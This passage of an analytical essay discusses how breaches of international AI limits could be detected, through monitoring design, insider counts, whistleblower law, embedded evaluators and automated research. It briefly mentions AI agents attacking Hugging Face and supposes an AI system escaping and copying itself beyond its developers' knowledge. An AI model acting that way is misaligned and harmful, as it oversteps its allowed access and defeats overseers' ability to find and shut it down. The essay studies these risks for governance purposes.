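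A better monitor can therefore make an agreement less likely. Daley recommends designing the system to report whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and to let the inspected side check what left the building. He calls this filterability. The sensor at the missile plant under the INF Treaty did something similar, but he admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI against a hostile state. He also wants joint tests before negotiating positions harden, though the scientists who ran such tests for the nuclear test ban took two decades.

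For a simple limit, such as a cap on the size of new data centres, it may be enough for governments to watch from outside, as they did in space. Outside observation requires nobody to hand over data, and rivals will do it whatever agreements they sign. Inspectors would mostly add risk in such a case.

The argument is weaker for finer limits. Better AI also makes satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records more revealing, and an agreement cannot limit what foreign spies conclude from them. A well-designed sensor might therefore expose less about a laboratory than an intelligence agency would learn by trying to answer the same question without one. Outside observation also leaves more doubt for opponents to exploit. Daley's argument seems to be a stronger case for choosing simple limits over complicated ones than for choosing satellites over inspectors.

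He also considers a more modest bargain, in which each side could continue its large training runs but would declare them and allow some monitoring. Cheating would bring less advantage, because a state could lawfully train the same model in the open. The leading state would still have little reason to join if it expected its lead to become permanent.

### How many people would know

Hundreds of people usually know about a large training run. Baker and colleagues counted the names that companies listed as contributors to three well-known models:

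| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. Still, the lists give a rough idea of how many people a secret project might have to trust. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so if a government recruited many of the best, their colleagues would probably notice they were gone.

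But hundreds of witnesses do not guarantee that a breach will come to light, as He Jiankui's confidants and the Soviet germ scientists showed. A project can also divide up knowledge, so that an engineer who keeps the chips running may not know what they are computing or what his government has told other governments about them. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the monitors regularly in person. Both measures would require an agreement. Under an unverified ban, an engineer might take part in a breach without realising that it was one.

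### Why AI researchers are less likely than geneticists to police themselves

Biologists have sometimes stopped dangerous work by agreement among themselves. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the US National Institutes of Health wrote safety rules and made following them a condition of its grants.

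AI researchers resemble these biologists in that few of them have the rarest skills. In most other ways, a limit would be harder to enforce on them. No licensing authority or research council controls their work, because the companies that employ them own or rent the computers and do not need grants. A researcher who loses a job for going too far can probably find another at a competitor.

Outsiders can examine a model after its release, much as they could have tested Clonaid's supposed clone, but a company can also keep a model for its own use. The employees who know about such a model often own shares whose value depends on its success. Many colleagues would very likely admire somebody who trained the world's most powerful model, since the leading companies openly aim to build such models. Until many more researchers regard some kinds of training as shameful, stigma will do little to enforce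 limits on them.

Letters and pledges in AI have a mixed record. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It received more than 30,000 signatures, but none of the leading companies announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company the same year.

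The Google protest achieved more because employees made a specific demand of their own employer, which needed to keep them. The 2023 letter asked every company to give up an advantage at the same time, without assuring any of them that the others would do so. Even the success at Google lasted only about seven years.

### Would insiders be free to speak?

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then released former employees from those terms. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept criticism, create anonymous ways to raise concerns and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out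 that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The law has since improved in some places. The European Union's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the act from August 2026, and the EU AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. These measures mostly help people who work in Europe, where few of the leading developers train their models.

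California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies more directly to the main companies. It forbids developers of very large models to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires the biggest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who noticed an unexplained training run might not qualify.

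In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect people across the American AI industry who report security weaknesses or violations of federal law. In August 2026, Barnett still listed whistleblower protection among the measures governments should adopt.

These laws protect employees who report a company to their own government, which is of little use if that government ordered the breach. An American who told Beijing about a secret military project could go to prison, and a Chinese engineer who told Washington would risk a harsher punishment. Pasechnik and Alibekov had to leave their country before they could speak freely. An international agreement could require each side to protect people who make such reports, but neither government could easily be sure that the other would do so.

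### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two American companies began to let outsiders work inside them. In October, Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" announced that the company had given six staff members from the evaluator METR access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

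This is a private form of inspection by the definition used here. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already shown what outsiders can find when a company lets them look. An assessor who can read internal messages and talk to engineers is also far more likely than a satellite to notice an undeclared training run. Unlike an employee, an assessor has no shares in the company and no career there to protect.

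The arrangement still depends on the company's consent. Six people cannot follow everything a large developer does, and assessors with a fixed scope may never see the work that matters. A company that expected to break a rule could narrow the assessors' access first. That might serve as a warning, but only if the assessors were free to report it. Like the auditors that companies hire, these assessors would do little to reassure Beijing. The scheme could become more useful between governments if each side's assessors included people the other trusted. Baker and colleagues propose something similar, in which a national verification office would hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

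### What changes when AI does the research

Every check that relies on insiders depends on large projects needing many people. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, a secret project could need far fewer people.

Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden training run has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in time. With 287 people, the number OpenAI listed for GPT-4, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. With 30 people it is 26 per cent, and with ten, under 10 per cent. The first figure is surely too high, because people's decisions to speak are not independent, just as they were not among He Jiankui's confidants. But the same objection applies to small groups, probably more strongly, because it is easier to find ten loyal people than 300.

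Automation would also undermine limits on research. Barnett notes that governments could regularly interview the few human experts, but rules aimed at people achieve much less if AI systems do the experiments. If automated research also finds more efficient training methods, the compute needed for a dangerous model will fall faster. A secret project would then be harder for rivals to find, because it would need fewer people and a smaller building.

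Some witnesses would remain. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still manage the organisation, build and maintain data centres and supervise the systems. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries agree on principles for their models, including a refusal to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems with a few years' work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government could remove this behaviour from its own models, but whoever did the work would know why.

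### Which breaches would come to light

Evidence that a red line unrelated to training had been breached would have to come from outside data centres. Only a small group with security clearance would know about a machine that could order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system on duty in 1985, but the Western public did not learn of it until 1993, when the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair described it.

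When chatbots pose as people, some of the victims complain. If a large company were responsible, many of its employees would also know. A small gang of fraudsters would have few people who knew, but there are so many other such gangs that investigators would learn of the practice even if they never found that one.

If an AI system escaped and copied itself, there might be no human witnesses at first. Even its developer might not know, so nobody could blow the whistle. The owners of the computers it reached would have the best chance of noticing. Barnett warns that such a dangerous system could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down once it had spread, so the owners would need to notice very early.

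| Red line | Visible from outside? | Known to many insiders? | Discovered in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | No | No, only a small cleared group | Probably not |
| Undisclosed impersonation of people | Partly, through victims and online platforms | Yes in a large company, no in a small gang | Too late for the first victims, but often early enough to stop a large operation |
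| Uncontrolled self-replication | Perhaps, to owners of the affected computers | Perhaps to nobody, if it is an accident | Uncertain, and less likely with every copy |
| Training far above the limit at a new site | Yes, during construction | Yes, for now | Probably, if governments act on what they see |
| Training far above the limit at an existing site | The building is visible, but not the run | Yes, for now | Only if somebody speaks within weeks |
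| Training above a low limit at a small site | Rarely | Probably not | Probably not |
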